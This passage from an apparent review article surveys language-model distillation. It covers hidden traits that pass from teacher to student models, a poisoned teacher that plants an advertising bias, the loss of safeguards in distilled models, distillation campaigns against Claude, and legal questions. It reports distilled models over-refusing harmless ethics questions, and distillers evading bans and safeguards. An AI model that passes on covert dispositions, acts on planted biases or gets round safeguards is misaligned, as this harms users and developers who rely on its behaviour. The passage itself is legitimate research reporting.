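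This guarantee covers only the first step of training, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, whereas real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a whole training run in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly. A tiny part of each update pointed towards better digit recognition, and its effect added up over the run. When the researchers removed that part, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, while the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

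In language models, the trait seems to pass mostly through one direction in the model's internal activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and that training the student on numbers the teacher generated shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Cancelling the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues saw transfer mainly between copies of one model.

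### How general is the effect?

Shared starting weights make transfer much stronger, but they aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, pretraining data and architecture of small base models. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much the probability rose in those runs.

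| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

These students trained on numbers the teacher generated. When the students instead wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied probabilities for it, as in on-policy distillation, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Keeping the animal out of the text is less effective in this setup, because the teacher's probabilities can still favour the animal.

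Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but found it weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Within Qwen, the effect also varied with what the teacher was primed to love. Training on numbers from a teacher primed to love Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06% to 78%, but students trained on numbers from a teacher primed to love elephants named elephants less often than the control did.

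Another dispute concerned LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaked when this set was of medium size and disappeared when all the model's weights were trainable. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the prompt it had trained on and 13% with an empty one. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, replied that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate throughout. With a tuned rate and up to a million examples, the trait passed to the student at every LoRA size and under full fine-tuning. So the effect isn't an artefact of LoRA, though LoRA lets it appear with far less data.

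More complex traits can pass too, at least between copies of the same model. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary Alpaca instructions, and training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on numbers it generated answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

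### Correct answers that change a student's priorities

Developers rarely train on random numbers, so ordinary worked solutions are a more realistic test. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two variants of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Both variants and the original model answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained students on these answers, using base models from Qwen and other families, and tested the students in scenarios where reaching a business goal risked hurting someone.

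| Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student avoids harm | Granite-4.1-8B student avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Original | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding | 58.7% | 51.5% |

Nothing in the answers concerned safety. Part of the signal came from the roughly 2% of positions where the two variants would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Excluding those positions from the loss shrank the gap between the extreme students by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't eliminate the gap. Later preference training on safety data made the students more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher were still less cautious than students of the original one.

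The researchers deliberately made these teachers differ. A second family of teachers, based on Mistral, had a weaker and less consistent influence. The experiment shows that a disposition can pass from one model family to another through correct answers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal distillation.

### Errors, opinions and filters

Many faults pass to the student through the visible content of the teacher's examples. If the teacher's mistakes are random, a student trained on many examples can average them out and even outperform the teacher. But *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) warns that a student can inherit consistent mistakes however much data it has. For example, a teacher that always names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, instead of Dodoma, will teach the student that error. Students can also copy a teacher's confident manner without acquiring its knowledge,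 as early models trained to imitate ChatGPT did.

A bias planted in a teacher can become stronger in its student. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes a teacher trained on poisoned data to advertise an invented organisation called Gibble. The teacher did so in 69.2% of its answers on the tasks used for distillation, and its student did so in 73.6%. The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive feeling about Stalin, Ronald Reagan and Catholicism can also pass between model families through normal-looking text, though only under some conditions.

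Filtering a teacher's data may not stop a trait from passing to students, because the filter removes only what it can recognise, and something else may carry the trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) removed between 39% and 84% of a biased teacher's recorded actions in three datasets, and students still acquired the bias. The filter also changed the mix of prompts, since some prompts lost all their examples. But with larger models the filter discarded little and the bias still passed, so the changed mix can't be the whole explanation.

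### Loss of variety

Data written by a model can also lack things that human data contains. If 1% of human answers take some unusual form and a developer samples 100 answers, the chance that none has this form is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a student that exactly copies the sample's frequencies will never produce the form, and neither will a later student trained only on that student's answers. More rare forms disappear as this process repeats.

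Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) by fine-tuning each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. The decline was minor when each round kept 10% of the original human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when generated text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Human data helps because it can restore what the generated text missed, so it has to cover rare cases. These experiments ran for several generations. Most distillation is a single round from a strong teacher, so the loss should be smaller.

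### Do safeguards survive distillation?

Some developers of proprietary models argue that models distilled from theirs gain the abilities without the safeguards. Some of the evidence offered for this instead shows a risk of publishing a model's weights, which exists whether or not the model learned from another. For example, a 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China states that anyone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few thousand dollars of computation.

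Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, ran actual tests, comparing distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Resists adversarial harmful requests | 80% | 20% |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refuses harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
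| Leaks private details after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |

The first row shows a serious failure, but the distilled models did better on privacy, and they refused too many harmless questions as well as too few harmful ones. The comparison also doesn't show that distillation removed any safeguards. Kini and colleagues didn't test the teacher, and one of their pairs compares DeepSeek's smallest distilled model with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DeepSeek built that model from a mathematics version of Qwen, so the student may never have had the safeguards it appears to have lost.

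Other tests show safety behaviour passing to the student. Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher made students more cautious, and training on the STAR-1 safety examples, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, made a distilled model much safer. Tang and Yen saw no consistent change in how students refused harmful requests, but their teachers barely differed in their own refusals, so there was little to pass on. Most likely, a student doesn't reliably learn refusals from mathematics and code alone, so a developer who wants them has to include them in the data.

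### When a reasoning model stops reasoning

Fine-tuning can also remove something a student learned from its teacher. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. The models quickly began to leave out their traces, because training on this data had in effect taught them to answer without them.

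Overall accuracy can hide a drop in how often a model writes a reasoning trace. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it writes a trace and 50% when it doesn't. If fine-tuning cuts the share of responses with a trace from 90% to 20%, accuracy falls from 77% to 56%. A developer might conclude that the model reasons less well, even though its accuracy with and without a trace hasn't changed. Twist and colleagues found this pattern in several settings, where accuracy stayed high on the responses that still had a trace.

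Adding distilled traces to the new data addresses the cause, since every example then includes reasoning before the answer. But a teacher has to write all the traces, which may be impractical for private or specialised data. Twist and colleagues found that they could preserve much of the behaviour with a simpler remedy. They left the empty trace section out of the loss, so that training didn't reward the model for leaving it empty.

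### What reading a demonstration can't reveal

A careful reader can catch a wrong answer, an obvious bias or a missing reasoning trace. Loss of variety shows only across a whole dataset, and a reader has no practical way to spot a trait passed on through word choices such as "how" or "rather". Two equally correct and well-written demonstrations can therefore differ in quality because different models wrote them. A developer needs to know which model wrote each demonstration and how that model behaves outside the task.

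The most direct check for hidden traits is to train a second student on the same prompts, answered by a trusted model, and compare the two students, as the original experiment did with its control. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) recommends doing this with as much data as the final model will use, because a trait that is invisible in a small trial may appear in a larger one. The test also has to cover related traits, which *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports often rise more than the teacher's own. A developer who tests only for a preference for owls could miss a new preference for eagles. The model can also change before its sampled answers do. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" climbed steadily for a thousand steps before the student began to name cats as its favourite animal.

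## How widely are proprietary models distilled without permission, and can it be stopped?

Demonstrations may come from a teacher model whose owner never agreed to their use in training. When Alpaca appeared in 2023, OpenAI's terms already prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In 2026, both companies accused Chinese developers of collecting their models' outputs anyway, on a very large scale.

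### The published counts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mostly wanted examples of coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and details of the requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same users.

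By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five. The daily averages below assume that "May–July" covers all 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
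| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so a count of its own requests would have missed those conversations.

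Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for its own engineering and research. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. Anyone testing Moonshot's Kimi models through the company's own service in that period might have been testing Claude.

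Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, an American think tank that takes the threat seriously, labels Anthropic's earlier figures as a provider's allegations and warns that they cover different periods. The counts also can't simply be added up, because many of the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June, for the period from 22 April to 5 June, are presumably included in the 151 million.

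Other American developers have published less. According to the online journal Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Google reported a campaign of about 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces.

On 8 September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Z.ai alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. Anthropic's list omits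 StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies don't mention, so the two lists together name eight companies.

Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both source models came out after that period, and R1 was already public in January 2025. Later versions of V3 could explain part of this. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI releases that model's weights freely. These errors don't undermine the general accusation, which several companies support from their own records, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model was distilled from which.

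### "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies"

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in July, before the two September reports. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) quotes the ministry as calling the American approach "AI hegemony". The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, that many US companies distil Chinese models, and that Chinese models had come out around the same time as leading American ones.

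The last argument is weak, because a developer can add distilled data late in training. Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The charge of a double standard is stronger, although many Chinese models are open-weight and some of their licences, including R1's, allow distillation.

American companies have also distilled one another's proprietary models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, testifying in his case against OpenAI's Sam Altman, acknowledged that xAI, which he founded, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Musk gave no figures and was a party to the case, but his testimony is more credible because he was admitting something about his own company. The published counts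 concern Chinese companies because those are the ones Anthropic investigated and chose to name, so they don't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

### How much has it helped?

The agencies say distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models. In February, Anthropic made the milder claim that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

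The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is important, but the scale only shows that the companies thought the data was worth collecting. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the same claim to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. The claim may still be true, but Anthropic's interests are a reason to want better evidence.

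In July, Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek's models were among the best in China, even though Anthropic's own figures showed it had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies accused in February. He suggested that DeepSeek's use of Claude might have been no more than what Musk described as normal.

The September count weakens this point, since 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is about 80 times the earlier total. DeepSeek's reputation rests largely on models it released before then, so the newer exchanges can't explain those models. But the February count covered only Claude, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of harvesting its models too. Exchange counts are also a poor measure of benefit. The s1 team fine-tuned a strong contest-mathematics model on 1,000 traces, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the six small models it distilled from R1. If most of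 the 150,000 exchanges in the February count contained good reasoning, they would have made a substantial fine-tuning set.

The same reasoning applies to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. Returns from distilled data diminish, so a company with a thousand times as many exchanges as another hasn't gained a thousand times as much. In the OpenThoughts experiments, the last million or so examples lowered one of the scores.

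Comparing national progress doesn't settle the matter either. SCSP shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap, as read from a chart, fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. It widened while, by the agencies' account, the campaigns were under way, though it might have widened more without them. SCSP says that convergence doesn't establish causation and that benchmark data can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

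Research on distillation suggests that harvested traces are of little use without a strong base model, which the accused companies had to build themselves. LIMO's examples, for instance, worked well on Qwen2.5 but poorly on the older Qwen1.5. Distillation probably saved the companies time and computation in the later stages of training, including the work of grading answers and cleaning data. Measuring the savings would require training the same base model with and without the harvested data. The accused companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish the result.

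### Finding the distillers

A single request made for distillation can look like any other, but many requests together can form a recognisable pattern, such as thousands of similar prompts from connected accounts that all target one ability. Anthropic trains classifiers to recognise these patterns, shares its findings with other companies, and asks users whose activity looks suspicious to prove their identity.

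Banning accounts alone has had a limited effect. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them together. 许 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt.

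Stronger protection can also shift distillation to another company's models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect examples of cybersecurity work from Claude Fable, gave up because the model's safeguards were spoiling the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought were weaker.

### Hiding the reasoning

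Distillers most want reasoning traces, so several developers show users only a summary or nothing at all. In Anthropic's own test of this defence, reported in 许, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, while one trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%.

How well summaries prevent distillation depends on the student's score before training. If it had solved 60% of the problems, summarising would have removed 8.6 of the 20.4 points it could have gained, or 42%. If it had solved 70%, summarising would have removed 83% of the possible gain. In either case, the student still learned something from the summaries.

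### Rewriting traces so that they teach less

Summaries also withhold information from legitimate users, who may want to check how a model reached its answer. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, looked for a rewriting that people could follow but students would learn less from. Their method, PART, relies on the fact that supervised fine-tuning reacts most strongly to tokens the student finds unlikely. For one token, the squared size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is

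Σ *p*ᵢ² + 1 − 2*p*

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the student gives to each possible token, and *p* is the probability of the token that actually appears in the trace. With only two possible tokens, the expression equals 0.02 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.62, or 81 times as much, when *p* is 0.1. Ding and colleagues found that many of the unlikely tokens in reasoning traces belong to asides such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which give a reader almost no information.

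PART makes two changes:

1. It removes these asides.
2. It puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that support it.

People are used to seeing the conclusion first, since mathematicians state a lemma before proving it. A model that learns to write this way has to produce the conclusion before working it out, which is much harder. A small 1.5-billion-parameter model does the rewriting, which adds about 4% to the computation.

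In a survey of 31 people, most thought the rewritten traces were about as informative as the originals, and respondents clearly preferred the rewritten versions to summaries. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.2% on AIME 2024 after training on the original traces and 46.9% after training on the rewritten ones, a loss of about two questions out of 30. Earlier researchers measured 16.5% and 26.7% for a closely related model without such training, so the rewriting probably removed only a fifth to a quarter of the gain from training on the original traces.

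Real distillers would also adapt. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a contest between a teacher that must stay useful and a student that gives more weight to the most valuable examples. Students that adapted in this way recovered substantially more ability against leading defences, on two mathematics benchmarks, than the usual tests had suggested. The paper concludes that strong distillation is still hard to stop. The difficulty is inherent in the product, because the outputs most useful to customers are often also the most useful for training a student.

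### Anthropic's October measures

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. 许 describes three kinds of measure:

- New accounts can no longer edit the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, and some models' reasoning is available only to the organisation that requested it.
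- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests.

This is the largest effect anyone has reported for a defence, but Anthropic calls the evidence early. The measure covers only extracted reasoning tokens, which Reuters reports fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Distillers can still collect final answers, which taught student models a good deal in several of the experiments described earlier. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so it would record a drop if distillers got better at hiding.

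If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by the same proportion, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain over three months, more than DeepSeek needed for its distilled models. The comparison is rough, because exchanges and reasoning tokens are different units and many exchanges were never training data, but it shows why a 90% reduction may slow a competitor by much less than 90%.

### What it costs everyone else

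Anthropic says it lost a meaningful amount of revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning away distillers. Ordinary customers are affected too, and some developers have to update software that relied on editing past conversations. The new classifier reportedly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests by mistake, but at that rate a business sending a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 blocked and still be charged for them.

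Successful distillation can also expose users' private information. Anthropic found that the conversations DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent to Claude included names, email addresses and company data. The people who typed this information probably didn't know another company would receive it.

Researchers mainly lose access to models' reasoning. The first version of s1 used reasoning traces from a Gemini model. A team repeating that work could not use a model that shows only summaries of its reasoning, and would need another teacher, most likely an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had often used those routes to gain access.

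The agencies also advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This could distort research, because a researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts to evaluate a model may look much like a distiller. If a company confused the two, the researcher would get worse answers without warning and might publish them as the model's real performance.

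## Is it lawful to train on a proprietary model's outputs?

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of illicit distillation but also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". The two statements are compatible because the complaint was about access. Anthropic said the companies had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

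Obtaining a model's outputs and training on them are separate acts, and different laws apply to each. Lee argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that legality depends on how someone gained access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access. No court appears to have ruled on distillation from a language model, and no developer appears to have sued anyone over it, so lawyers have to argue from cases on other subjects, such as insurance quotes and police databases. Most of the discussion concerns American law because the companies that object are mainly American.

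### Contract

The simplest claim is breach of contract. Anyone who opens an account agrees to the provider's terms, such as OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms also prohibit harvesting Claude's responses for training, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that all three companies are looking for distillation attempts that violate their terms.

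*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of five providers as of November 2025. All five had some rule against abusing the platform, often covering ban evasion or getting around safeguards. The rules were easy to find for Anthropic and much harder for Google, whose policies are spread across many products.

It can be unclear which models a ban on building competing models covers. A general chatbot competes with ChatGPT, while a small model that sorts a company's support tickets probably doesn't. A university's open-weight assistant could be argued either way.

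The bigger weakness is that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads ChatGPT's answers from a public dataset does not agree to OpenAI's terms by doing so. But if that person also has a ChatGPT account, and the terms cover any output of the service and not just the outputs a customer generated, those terms could apply to the downloaded answers too.

A company can also be liable for persuading someone else to break a contract, which is called tortious interference. Thomson Reuters made this claim, alongside a copyright claim, against the legal start-up ROSS. Tortious interference normally requires that the defendant knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach, so paying a vendor to collect conversations with Claude is riskier than downloading an existing dataset.

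A provider that proves a breach still has to prove its loss. The Alpaca team paid OpenAI for its demonstrations, so OpenAI didn't lose a fee. Any loss would be business that went to a rival, and OpenAI would have to show how much of the rival's success came from the outputs. As with the Chinese developers, hardly anyone outside the rival company could measure that. In practice, the provider's main remedy is to close the account.

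Copyright law could also defeat the claim. Contracts are a matter of state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Appeals courts disagree about when contract rights are equivalent. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory on disc, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, affects only its parties. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a website's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying song lyrics, reasoning that the right to enforce a promise not to copy was equivalent to copyright.

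Genius didn't own the lyrics, and an AI developer may not own its model's answers either. But the developers' terms might survive even under the stricter approach, because a promise not to build a competing product is less like copyright than a promise not to copy is.

### Copyright

Copyright would be a much more powerful tool, because it applies to people who never agreed to any terms. But in the United States an AI system can't be an author, and Sokhansanj notes that the law protects a model's output only when a person contributed enough to it. Distillation also doesn't copy the parts of a model that copyright could plausibly cover, such as its software code.

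Some outputs would not qualify for copyright for a second reason. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, the expression "merges" with the idea and nobody can own it. For example, anyone could copy "It is Dodoma." even if a person had written it.

Other people may have better copyright claims than the developer. Customers wrote the prompts in harvested conversations, and a model sometimes reproduces passages from its training data. Someone who selects the best thousand answers from a large pool might own a thin copyright in the selection, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that an original choice or arrangement of unprotected facts can qualify. That right wouldn't stop anyone from using the individual answers.

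Even if a developer owns its model's outputs, a distiller could argue that training on them is fair use, an exception that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. The closest appellate ruling is the Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (29 September 2026).

ROSS was building a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. To help train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The passages came from opinions, which nobody owns. But the contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw service. The trial court found that the contractor had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no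 reasonable juror could deny it.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the appeals court, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use wasn't fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. According to Lerner David's *AI Training Held To Constitute Copyright Infringement*, the trial court had thought the headnotes were "far from the most creative works", and ROSS never showed them to the public, but the court gave more weight to the harm to Thomson Reuters's market.

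Both courts limited their rulings. The trial judge wrote that "only non-generative AI is before me today", and the appeals court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case about a tool that creates no new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately.

Lawyers already disagree about the ruling. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that the court's reasoning threatens developers of language models. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger rule wrong, which would matter a great deal for short summaries of the law.

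### The double standard argument

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all defend training on other people's writing as fair use. Critics reply that a company that trains on books without permission has little ground to object when others train on its model's outputs. Fortune (2026), for example, reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion the company paid to settle a lawsuit by authors.

The argument is fair as a criticism of the companies' rhetoric, but it has two gaps as a legal argument. First, a developer could accept that training is generally fair use and still argue that distillation is different. A student model built to replace its teacher competes with it directly, as ROSS did with Westlaw, whereas a chatbot is a less obvious replacement for a novel. Second, fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so it doesn't excuse using a false identity or breaking a contract.

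The settlement illustrates the same distinction between obtaining text and training on it. According to Fortune, the authors accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries instead of buying and scanning copies. Anthropic's complaint about the Chinese companies is also mostly about how they obtained the text. But many websites' terms also forbid automated copying, so developers who have ignored such terms would have trouble claiming that their own deserve special respect.

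### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A model's weights and training methods can qualify. Sokhansanj argues that ordinary outputs can't, because anyone with an account can see them. Federal law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by examining it. A distiller with a properly opened account could say it was reverse engineering the model.

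The best precedent for the developers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, decided by the Eleventh Circuit in 2020. Compulife gave away life insurance quotes one at a time on its website. Its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. The court allowed a trade secret claim to go ahead, even though each quote was public, because taking so many could amount to taking the secret database behind them.

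A developer could argue that millions of exchanges expose its model in the same way. Sokhansanj thinks this applies the case too broadly, since Compulife had a database to protect and had also alleged that software code was copied. A rough calculation supports his first point. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so even 151 million exchanges couldn't copy a meaningful share of a model's answers. But a student model can learn a skill from a small sample of those answers, which could harm the developer commercially as much as copying a database would.

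Sokhansanj wrote in July that the analysis would change if distillers were getting hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of it. The claim about the lack of evidence now looks out of date, because Anthropic reported in October a sharp fall in how much reasoning distillers were extracting, so they had evidently been getting some. Reasoning that a developer deliberately hides is much more likely to qualify as a trade secret than an answer it shows to every customer. Federal law also lists misrepresentation among the improper ways of acquiring a secret, so the use of false accounts is relevant.

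Such a claim would still be untested. A court would have to decide whether reasoning generated in response to a customer's own prompt is the developer's secret, and whether safeguards that thousands of accounts got around were reasonable. In one recent lawsuit, the plaintiff claimed that a rival had stolen trade secrets by jailbreaking an AI system, or using prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Observers doubted the claim, according to Sokhansanj, and the parties settled before a court could rule on it.

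### Computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits people from using a computer without authorisation or exceeding their authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who took money to look up a number plate in a database. He broke his department's rules, but he didn't violate the Act because he was entitled to use the database. For the same reason, a paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers has probably broken only a contract.

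Someone the provider has shut out is in a different position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it by letter to stop and blocked its IP address. Sokhansanj points to a newer case, *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's details to get protected records from a public state website.

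This is why the false accounts matter more than the broken terms. If Anthropic could prove that Alibaba knew its first group of accounts had been banned and also controlled the replacements, Anthropic would have a reasonable claim under the Act, and prosecutors might have a case too.

The Supreme Court left open whether a limit on access has to be technical or can be set by contract, so a provider whose terms exclude customers in China has a stronger case if it also blocks Chinese IP addresses. The Court also described the losses the Act covers as technological harms, such as damaged files. A provider could probably recover what it spent investigating and responding to the accounts, but perhaps not the business it lost to a better-trained rival.

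### Patents, competition law and other countries

Patents have played almost no part in the dispute. A patent covers a particular invention, and Sokhansanj notes that distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. The leading developers haven't claimed that it does.

Competition law could restrict how the developers respond to distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. A court is unlikely to object to them warning one another about fraudulent accounts. An agreement between rivals to refuse the same customers or impose the same restrictions would be legally riskier, since it could keep competitors out of the market. Sokhansanj recommends official guidance or a narrow exemption that would let the developers share such warnings safely.

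A start-up might also argue that the ban on building competing models is anticompetitive. That would be hard to prove while several developers sell strong models and others give theirs away, because companies can generally choose their customers.

The law varies outside the United States. When a computer generates a work without a human author, British copyright law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, but it isn't clear whether that would be the developer or the user. The European Union gives databases a separate right, but it rewards investment in gathering existing data more than in creating new data, so it suits model outputs poorly. China revised its unfair competition law in 2025 to prohibit businesses from obtaining a competitor's data by fraud or by getting around technical controls, so on paper an American developer might have a better claim under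 Chinese law than under American copyright law.

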